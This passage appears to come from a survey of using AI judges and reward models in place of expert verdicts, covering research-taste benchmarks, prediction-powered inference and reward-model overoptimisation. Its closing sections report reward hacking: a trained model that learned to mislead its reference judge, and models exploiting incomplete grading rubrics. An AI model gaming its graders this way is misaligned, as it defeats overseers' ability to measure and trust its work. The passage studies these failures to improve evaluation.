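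The gap between models and people is uncertain too. When the team removed every pair containing one of the four most common proposals, 52 pairs remained. Human agreement on these fell to about 70%, and Fable 5 scored 62%. Measuring a model's accuracy to within 5 points would take about 370 independent pairs. The team's schedule implies about 90 hours of researchers' time for the existing 92 pairs, so 370 pairs might take around 370 hours.

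Models that were strong at other work did not reliably do well on this test. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, released the month after Fable 5, were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that they scored only 51% and 48%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so these results don't show that the two models have worse judgment than Fable 5.

### Were the people and the models given a fair test?

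Researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals alone and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. This is closer to one of Ought's fast judgments than to the careful evaluation an overseer would want to predict. In a separate comparison without a discussion stage, researchers preferred proposals from the team's full drafting process to those from an unaided Opus 4.6 about half the time. They also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result is little evidence of whether the process helped. Baig and colleagues concluded that the reviewers had needed more time and a discussion.

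Readers of the benchmark also objected that the models couldn't discuss their answers or search the web. One of the team replied that varying a model's reasoning effort was a more principled test than staging a discussion, since a good reasoning model should use the extra effort better than a simple script would. But he accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The distinction matters because researchers did less well alone. Before discussion, even their strongly confident judgments with a two-point gap agreed with other people's only 59% of the time for proposals answering different questions. The figure comes from different pairs than the final 92, so it can't be compared directly with Fable 5's 60%, but it suggests that the model may not be far behind a researcher working alone.

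The way the team chose the proposals may have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6, which scored 45% on the benchmark, had already discarded the drafts it thought were weak, so the remaining ones probably differed mostly in ways it could not recognise. Similar models may have had the same disadvantage. All of them might do better at choosing among unfiltered drafts, which is what an organisation would use them for.

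The labels also reflect the tastes of only a few people. One researcher set 38 of the 92, and two together set 65. When the team showed models examples of these researchers' past scores and comments, some models improved and others got worse. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules about which techniques a researcher liked. A model could use such rules to raise its score without getting better at recognising good research.

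Novelty may be more useful for predicting the researchers' preferences. Five leading models were asked which proposal in each pair was more novel, and their answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. But the answers had almost no correlation with the models' own preferences for three of the models, and only a weak one for the other two. The models seem to have had relevant information that they did not use, and a modest number of expert verdicts might be enough to teach them to use it. Anyone trying this would have to test it on new proposals, because the pattern was found in the same 92 pairs.

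### Citations and follow-up experiments

A safety researcher's preference for a proposal is not evidence that the project would succeed. One alternative is to predict how much other researchers will use the work. TastyBench, a small benchmark that Baig and colleagues list among related work, ranks 38 papers on training language models by *citation velocity*, the rate at which each paper gained citations over its first 15 months. Models were given short descriptions of the papers' ideas, without the results, and asked to compare them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all released in 2025, were about equally bad at predicting the ranking.

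Citation counts are easy to collect, but they grow slowly and partly reflect how fashionable a topic is. A paper can also be cited because later researchers keep finding faults in it. The main drawback for an overseer is that citations measure how useful researchers found a paper, and a method can be very useful for building more capable AI without making it safer.

Another approach is to test whether models can predict what good researchers did next. In *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, models read the main finding of a safety paper and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments. For one of the four papers, the models together proposed all eight experiments the researchers had run, and for another only two of seven. Fable 5 did no better than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. This kind of test counts a proposal as a mistake if it matches nothing in the paper, but it may still be a good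 experiment, because the researchers took only one of many reasonable routes.

### Predicting which idea works

An experiment's measured result is a more objective target for prediction than a researcher's preference. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two competing ideas from a published paper, such as two ways of bypassing a chatbot's safety training, and asked which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool that searched older papers. It chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

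Training made most of the difference, since GPT-4.1 scored only about 52% with the same search tool beforehand. But the scoring was strict. Each model judged every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and a pair counted as wrong if the answers conflicted, so random guessing would score 25%, not 50%. If GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers on 70% of pairs, for example, it was right about 74% of those. Its score may therefore understate how well it could predict which ideas work before training.

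Wen and colleagues tested whether the system was simply picking the newer idea, since papers usually report that the new method beat the old ones. Its accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it either, though it slightly favoured longer descriptions. Its accuracy was 63.6% on a separate set of 35 unpublished ideas, which it could not have read about.

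They also compared the system with 25 language researchers on 45 pairs of ideas. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority was right on 22 pairs, while the system was right on 29. A difference of seven pairs could be chance, but the researchers' result is still a warning about using agreement as a measure of quality. Individual researchers matched their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had flipped coins. They agreed little more than chance would produce, and that extra agreement did not help them pick the better idea.

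Training data is much easier to collect for this task than for TASTE. Other researchers have already run and published the experiments, so software can extract thousands of results, whereas each usable TASTE pair took about an hour of a safety researcher's time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) built a similar dataset from public leaderboards and found that small trained models could match or beat leading general ones. It did not test how much using such a model to pick ideas helps a real project.

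### When a system can run the experiment

If experiments take few resources, an AI system can try an idea instead of predicting whether it will work. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could measure how often each failure still occurred, so they did not need to predict which of their ideas experts would like.

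*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight AI research problems. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't contradict the results of TASTE, where the model had to judge whether a problem was worth studying at all, with no results to learn from. In TasteVal, the model received the problem and could learn from each experiment before planning the next.

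Even in research with a measurable goal, somebody has to decide which measures are worth improving, and some problems are hard to turn into a number, as frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*. One such problem is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. An agent can show that its method reduces deception in a small model today, but the most important result may come from a system that nobody has built yet.

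### Which verdict should an overseer want?

A project's value depends on how likely it is to work and how much it would help if it did. Suppose one proposal has a 60% chance of success and would be worth 2 units of safety progress, while another has a 20% chance and would be worth 10. Their expected values are 1.2 and 2. A model that predicts only experimental success will rank the first higher. An expert who sees the importance of the second but gives it only a 10% chance will also rank the first higher, because they will estimate the second's expected value at 1.

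An overseer could therefore ask for separate predictions of whether a project will work and how much its success would matter. The first can be trained and tested on results from past experiments, without using anyone's preferences. Experts can then judge how much a success would matter, if possible after discussing it and with more than ten minutes to decide. This split would also separate two of the largest sources of disagreement in TASTE, facts and priorities.

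Many safety projects have no single measure of success. The best available way to evaluate them is probably to have an expert judge the *finished* work, because the expert can then see what the experiments found, check whether the conclusions follow, and say whether the project was worth doing. Predicting that judgment from the proposal is harder than predicting the expert's first impression, but a correct prediction is much more useful for deciding what to fund.

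A verdict on finished work also takes a lot of effort to audit, because the random sample has to include some proposals that the predictor scored low, and someone has to carry them out. For a benchmark like TASTE, including such proposals only means reading a few more pages.

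## Correcting an automatic judge with a sample of human verdicts

People comparing two AI systems usually want an average, such as the share of each system's answers that an expert would approve. An average is one of the easier things to predict. A model, usually called a *judge*, grades every answer, and experts grade a random few to show how far off the judge's average is.

The research organisation RAND found that a simple automatic judge sometimes matched or beat non-experts at grading, though experts are harder to match. The judge took less than a thousandth of the time and money that non-experts needed.

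### How often automatic graders agree with people

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Professionals wrote the tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts from the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a human professional's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, so OpenAI also trained a grader, based on GPT-5, to make the comparisons for the 220 tasks it published.

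The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, and two experts agreed 70.8% of the time. When one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner, it counts as half an agreement, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Both figures are therefore closer to chance than they look. The grader also agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour output like their own. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that needed internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts, but automatic grading of these tasks has become routine. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes ranking new models on the same 220 tasks with a panel of judges.

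Automatic tests of computer code make more one-sided errors. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, a system solves a problem if its change to the code passes a set of tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the benchmark's projects without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They were not perfectly consistent with the projects' past decisions, accepting only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Even after an adjustment for this inconsistency, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Acceptable changes rarely failed the tests. In a small check of changes that had failed, the maintainers found an acceptable one for only one of 27 problems.

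With the same adjustment, the systems' average score was 24 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers. The systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, so the gap does not show what they could have achieved with more help. Running the tests on thousands more problems would make the test score more precise but would not remove the gap. Many evaluations have this weakness. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most either treat a judge's grades as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining its answers to several prompts.

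### Adding the average error back

The average human verdict on a set of items can be split into two parts:

average human verdict = average judge grade + average of (human verdict − judge grade).

The judge can grade thousands of items, so the organiser can measure its average verdict very precisely. Measuring how far human verdicts differ from the judge's on average requires human grading, but the organiser can estimate this difference from a random audit. Adding the difference to the judge's average is called *prediction-powered inference*, a method Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023.

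Suppose people would pass 70% of a system's answers. They audit 200 at random, and the judge grades those 200 and another 10,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the audited answers match the true rates exactly:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 132 | 24 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 36 |

People passed 140 of the 200 answers (70%) and the judge passed 156 (78%), so the judge's pass rate was 8 percentage points too high. If the judge passes 77% of the other 10,000 answers, subtracting those 8 points gives a corrected estimate of 69%.

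The correction works on average however biased the judge is, because a judge that is too generous raises its own average score and lowers the average human-minus-judge difference by the same amount. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for pass-or-fail grades and samples of any size. The approach also works for more complicated averages. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search results, where people grade single documents but the score is for a whole list.

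The organiser could also have ignored the judge and reported the 70% from the audit, which is right on average as well. The judge helps by reducing the effect of luck in which answers people happened to audit. The same corrected estimate can be written as

70% + (77% − 78%) = 69%.

The judge passed a slightly higher share of the audited answers than of the others, which suggests that the audited answers were slightly better than usual. The correction lowers the estimate to allow for this.

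*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) separates the remaining uncertainty into two sources, the variation in the judge's grades across the large set and the variation in its errors across the audited set. In the example, the judge's grades have a variance of 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172. Its errors are −1, 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.154. The variance of the estimate is therefore

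0.172/10,000 + 0.154/200 = 0.00079,

and its square root, the standard error, is 2.8 percentage points. Human verdicts alone give 0.21/200 = 0.00105, or 3.2 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty that remains comes from the 200 audits.

### Deciding how much weight to give the judge

A poor judge can make this estimate worse than the human verdicts alone. If its grades have nothing to do with people's verdicts, the difference between the two varies more than the verdicts do. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

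estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the audited items).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human verdicts. Let σ_Y be the standard deviation of the verdicts, σ_F that of the judge's grades, and ρ the correlation between them. With *n* audited items and *N* others, the variance of the estimate is

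σ_Y²/*n* − 2λρσ_Yσ_F/*n* + λ²σ_F²(1/*n* + 1/*N*).

The middle term is the benefit of the judge's information and the last is the cost of the noise in its grades. The total is smallest when

λ = ρ(σ_Y/σ_F) × *N*/(*n* + *N*),

and putting that value back in gives

variance = (σ_Y²/*n*) × (1 − ρ²*N*/(*n* + *N*)).

The first factor is the variance from human verdicts alone, and the second is the fraction of that variance that remains when the judge is used too. In the example, ρ is 0.6 and the best λ is about 0.65. The second factor is 1 − 0.36 × 10,000/10,200 = 0.647, which lowers the standard error from 3.2 points to 2.6. Getting that precision from people alone would take 200/0.647, or about 309 verdicts. If each verdict takes an hour, as in GDPval, using the judge saves more than 100 hours of expert time.

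The formula also gives the number of human verdicts needed for a target precision. Reaching a standard error of 2 points would take 525 human verdicts without this judge, or about 342 with it.

Collecting more machine grades would barely help. As *N* grows without limit, the value of each human verdict rises only to 1/(1 − ρ²) times its original value. That is 1.56 in the example, which would make the 200 audits worth 313 verdicts instead of 309. Only a judge with a higher correlation can do much better:

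| Correlation between judge and people | What 100 human verdicts are worth, with unlimited machine grades |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 156 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

By this measure, market prices as accurate as those in the four early replication markets, with a correlation of 0.58, would make 100 replications as informative about a field's replication rate as about 151 without the prices.

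GDPval's grader would reduce the need for expert verdicts much less. When wins and losses are about equally common, the correlation is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one. Ignoring ties, the grader's 65.7% agreement with experts implies a correlation of only 0.31. At that correlation, 100 expert verdicts combined with the grader's would be about as informative as 111 expert verdicts alone. Even unlimited verdicts from a second expert, used in place of the grader's, would raise that figure only to about 121, because experts often disagree with one another.

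The best weight isn't known in advance, so the organiser has to estimate it from the audited items. The *PPI++* estimate is guaranteed to be no worse than one from human verdicts alone only when the sample is large. *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds that in small samples, errors in the estimated weight can cancel the benefit of using the judge if its correlation with human verdicts is too low. If 15 audits show a correlation of 0.6, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.85. With 200 audits, it narrows to between 0.50 and 0.68.

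*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package that reports corrected results only when it has at least 15 human verdicts. In the paper's simulations of more than 2,000 situations with no real difference to find, the corrected tests kept false alarms at about the intended rate, even when the simulated judge had several biases at once.

### Savings in practice

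In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues (2024) tested the tuned method on datasets with known answers. They hid most of the answers, estimated the score using the rest and an automatic judge, and repeated this with 250 random splits.

- *Image recognition.* Five models had to name the object in a photograph, and each model's confidence in its own answer served as the judge's grade. The known answers were worth about 50% more than without the judge.
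- *Proteins.* Seven models predicted how well mutated proteins would work, and an eighth served as the judge. The gain was again about 50%. The untuned method did worse here than using no judge at all.
- *Chatbots.* GPT-4 judged which of two chatbots had given the better answer. Human preferences were worth 20 to 25% more for estimating the strengths of six chatbots.

A gain of 50% means that 100 human verdicts combined with the judge give the same precision as 150 without it, so an organiser could collect a third fewer. A gain of 20 to 25% saves between a sixth and a fifth of the verdicts. When Boyeau and colleagues used a judge whose grades were unrelated to the truth, the tuning set the judge's weight to zero and the result was as good as using no judge.

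These experiments took the number of human verdicts as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how an organiser with a fixed budget should divide it between the two kinds of grade. Let *c* be the cost of a machine grade as a fraction of the cost of a human verdict, *v* the variance of the human verdicts, and *e* the judge's mean squared error. If people audit every item with the same probability, the best probability is

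√(*c* × *e*/(*v* − *e*)).

If *e* is close to *v* or above it, the judge is not worth using and people should grade everything.

In the running example, people passed 85% of the answers that the judge passed and 18% of those it failed. Using these percentages as the judge's grades brings its mean squared error down to 0.134, compared with a variance of 0.21. If a human verdict costs 1,000 times as much as a machine grade, the best audit rate is

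√(0.001 × 0.134/0.076) = 0.042,

or about one item in 24. Reaching a given precision then costs about a third less than with people alone. If a human verdict costs only 20 times as much, the best rate is about 30% and the saving is 13%. The calculation assumes that there are always more items to grade.

An organiser can save more by auditing items more often when the judge is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best probability of auditing an item is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, with the most doubtful items always audited. If the judge gives one answer a 60% chance of passing and another a 99% chance, the organiser should audit the first about five times as often. To keep the estimate right on average, the organiser divides each error found by the probability that the item was audited, just as the decision market divided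 its payments.

An overconfident judge is a serious problem when the items it is confident about are rarely audited. If an item has a 1% chance of being audited, an error found in it counts 100 times, so a few confident mistakes can throw the estimate off badly.

On comparisons between two chatbots, this method reportedly needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive grader alone would have needed to reach a typical error of 5 percentage points. It needed about 50% on a version of the data with only the easiest and hardest comparisons. But in both tests the expensive grader was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which judged each comparison ten times, and the cheap grader was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's choices. One model may be much easier to predict than a group of people.

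Angelopoulos and colleagues also ran a test with real human verdicts on whether an answer was correct and supported by a given document. The judge still helped, but auditing doubtful items more often was only slightly better than using a fixed rate, because the judge estimated its own errors poorly. The largest savings came with audit rates based on earlier comparisons between other chatbots. Without such data, people first had to grade 200 items to set the rates, and the gains were smaller.

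### When the judge is no better than the system

Developers most want help evaluating their newest systems, which may be better than any available judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can at best halve the number of human verdicts needed. An evaluation that would take 1,000 human verdicts without a judge still takes at least 500, however many machine grades the organiser collects.

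Suppose people would pass 90 of a system's 100 answers and the judge disagrees with them about ten, so it makes as many mistakes as the system. The judge is most useful if it catches all ten bad answers and wrongly fails ten good ones. Even then, half of the answers it fails are good, the squared correlation is 0.44, and each human verdict is worth 1.8 verdicts used without the judge. If the judge instead misses five bad answers and wrongly fails five good ones, it still agrees with people 90% of the time, but each human verdict is worth only 1.25. In the best case, the value of a human verdict approaches 2 as the system's failures become rarer, provided the judge still makes as many mistakes as the system.

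The proof makes several assumptions:

- People's verdicts and the judge's grades are either pass or fail.
- People audit items chosen uniformly at random.
- The estimate has to be right on average, with no assumptions about what kinds of mistakes the judge makes.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the system passes.

The last assumption compares the judge's agreement rate with the system's pass rate, which is a sensible comparison of ability only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Checking is sometimes much easier, and a developer may have enough data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four. In the running example, the judge agrees with people 84% of the time about a system that passes 70% of the time, so the limit of two does not apply, although the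 savings are still below two.

Relaxing the other assumptions helps only modestly. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. Dividing the items into groups and auditing each separately can help somewhat, but in their tests on leading systems, adding a judge to this kind of sampling rarely reduced the number of human verdicts needed by more than half.

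They also measured the largest possible reduction in human verdicts needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbots. When the judge gave pass-or-fail grades, each human verdict combined with those grades was worth less than two human verdicts alone, and often much less, except when leading models judged a far weaker one. When the judge gave probabilities, the figure also slightly exceeded two for a model about 5 points less accurate than the judge. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on how capable the models are. The same limit will apply to a better judge when it grades a system at least as good as itself.

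A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge reduces the number of human verdicts needed. Suppose people pass 90% of answers and the judge passes a random 90%, regardless of their content. The judge agrees with people 82% of the time and its pass rate is exactly right, but its correlation with their verdicts is zero. The organiser can't trust that pass rate without checking it against human verdicts, which takes as many verdicts as measuring the pass rate directly. Reports on a judge's performance should therefore give its correlation with human verdicts as well as its agreement rate.

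### Single answers, rare failures and new systems

Correcting the average does not correct individual grades. In the running example, people would fail about 15% of the answers that the judge passes. That is nearly 1,200 of the 10,000 unaudited answers, and the corrected pass rate does not identify them. A company deciding whether to send a particular answer to a customer still has only the judge's grade.

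Rare failures are a bigger problem for safety, because small random audits usually miss them. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and the judge passes every dangerous one, people would have to audit about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If an audit of 200 finds none, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5%, or 150 in 10,000. If it finds one, the estimate is 0.5%, five times the true rate. Auditing mostly the answers that the judge is unsure about helps only if the dangerous ones are among them. If the judge is confident that the dangerous answers are safe, people will audit them less often than the rest.

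The correction can also go out of date. Suppose the organiser keeps the −8-point correction from the example and uses the judge on harder questions, where people would pass only 50% of the answers. In the original audit, the judge passed 94% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. If it does the same on the harder questions, it will pass 67% of the answers, and the corrected estimate will be 59%, which is 9 points too high.

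*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction that can stay accurate after such a change. In the example, the organiser would use the judge's two pass rates to calculate what share of good answers would make it pass 67% of all answers. This gives the correct 50%, provided the two rates have stayed the same. But bad answers to hard questions may also be harder to recognise. If the judge now passes 60% of bad answers, it will pass 77% of all answers, and the two methods will give 68% and 69%, although the true share is still 50%. The organiser would need new human verdicts to detect the error.

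A new AI system can cause the same problem even if the questions don't change. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks a system's answer correct if it matches the judge's. System A gets the same 80 right and ten of the others, so its true score is 90. System B gets the same 80 right and 15 of the others, so its true score is 95. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right, so it gives A 90 points and B only 85.

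The correct adjustment is zero for A and ten points for B, so an organiser who measured the adjustment on A and applied it to B would rank the better system lower. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when the systems correctly answer every question that the judge does. When they used Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, to judge ten leading models, the resulting ranking was badly out of order, though not fully reversed.

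Each new system, and each new version of an old one, therefore needs its own random audit, especially when developers have trained it to earn higher grades from the judge.

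## Reward models: training a system against predicted ratings

Most chatbots are trained with a *reward model*, which learns to predict human ratings. A second model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This is the most widespread use of predicted verdicts. A developer can audit a finished system once and correct its average grade, but this is harder during training, which changes the system thousands of times, each time favouring outputs that the predictor rates highly. Authors who polish their papers for an AI reviewer also adapt to a predictor, but a model in training does so automatically, over a million attempts or more.

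### Learning a score from comparisons

People compare two outputs more consistently than they give marks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors took three to five seconds to say which clip was better. The reward model gives each clip a score *r* and converts the two scores into a probability:

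*P*(person prefers clip 1) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise its *loss*, which adds up over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ log *P*(the clip the person chose).

If two clips have scores of 2 and 1, the model gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred, as it would whenever the first score is higher by 1. The comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the person prefers the first clip and 1.31 if they prefer the second. This loss is the logarithmic scoring rule that the organisers used for Van Nostrand's forecasters, so a reward model also does best by giving accurate probabilities.

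Three processes ran side by side:

1. The system acted in the game or simulation, and *reinforcement learning* made the actions with high predicted rewards more likely.
2. A program picked pairs of clips from the system's behaviour and sent them to a person.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

People judged less than 1% of what the system did. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

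The results were much worse when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the rallies never ended. The reward model had captured only part of the real goal, and training had caused a distribution shift by moving the system into situations that the early clips did not cover.

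### The true score rises and then falls

Tracking this decline with real people would take an enormous number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its labels. The researchers then selected answers that a small model scored highly, or trained a system to produce them, and used the large model to measure the "true" score.

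They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself is trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. With both methods, the reward model's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. They called this decline *overoptimisation*.

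They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the true score *R*, measured from the original model's average, followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

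Here α describes the initial gain and β how strongly overoptimisation pulls the score back down. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

The best-of-*n* curve has slope α − 2β*d*, so it peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where the true score is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.8 standard deviations when *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 raises *d* to 3.16 and cuts the gain to 0.53, so a developer would use about 400 times as much computing power to get worse answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

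The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

The same pattern appears when developers train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

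### Why accuracy on ordinary items does not settle the matter

Developers usually test a reward model on a random set of ordinary answers, but training searches for the answers the model scores highest. Two reward models can look equally accurate on the random set and behave very differently during training.

Suppose true scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each predicted score is the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. If predicted and true scores have a correlation of 0.6, the item with the highest predicted score out of 1,000 has an expected true score of 0.6 × 3.24 = 1.9. Its predicted score is much too high, at about 5.4, but choosing from more items still raises the expected true score of the chosen item.

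Suppose another predictor is exactly right about 99 items in 100 and makes large errors on the rest, with a standard deviation of 13.3. Its correlation with the true scores is also 0.6.

| Number of items to choose from | Expected true score of the top item, normal errors | Expected true score of the top item, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
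| 10,000 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

The second predictor is better for picking from 10 or 100 items. Among 1,000 items, though, it makes about ten large errors, and the item it rates highest is nearly always one of them. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this problem, since a random sample of 100 items has a 37% chance of containing no large errors.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a stronger result for *heavy-tailed* errors, where extreme errors are far more common than under a normal curve. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high predicted reward while being no more useful than before training. Penalising KL divergence does not prevent this. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, so the result is mostly a warning about future ones.

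The gain can also be lost when errors are not heavy-tailed. Gao and colleagues point out that the true score in their experiment would never have fallen if the errors had been independent and normal. They attribute the fall mostly to errors that grow as the answers become more unusual. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones tend to be better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

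*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' ordinary accuracy with their results in training. A large language model served as the reference judge, and smaller judges learned to predict its scores. Some gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The table shows their agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

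| Judge used in training | Agreement on ordinary answers | Trained model's final score from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | Low |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning first copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed, and the two small reasoning judges differed by less than one point. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty did not stop it.

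Even the one apparent success was not real. When Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring answers, they found that the trained model hardly answered the questions and had instead learned a reliable way to mislead the reference judge. The same trick worked on the model that judges a public benchmark, where the small trained model beat some leading systems at creative writing. From the reference judge's scores alone, reasoning judges would have seemed to solve the problem.

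### Better graders and incomplete rubrics

Many developers now replace the single score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each question, and have a language model check which ones an answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader. A panel of three leading models checked the results. On ordinary answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

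Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the grader that the whole panel rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. A better grader therefore helped a great deal, but both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

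The rubrics were a problem even with the strong grader. When a panel of three models compared medical answers using the rubric, it chose the trained model's answer over the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it chose the original's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

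An organiser who audited these answers with the same rubric would have concluded that training had worked. The evidence is limited because the panel consisted of models and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once. But the same judges expressed both preferences about the same answers, so a weak grader can't explain the disagreement.

Researchers have started to work on the rubrics themselves. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout* hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model never trains against the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faulty criteria before training starts. Hiding criteria makes a fixed rubric harder to exploit, but it doesn't add any that are missing.

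### Limits on optimisation and fresh labels

A developer can stop training before the true score falls. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the predicted score doesn't show when the true score is about to fall. In the runs with the weak grader, the grader's score was highest at or near the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked.

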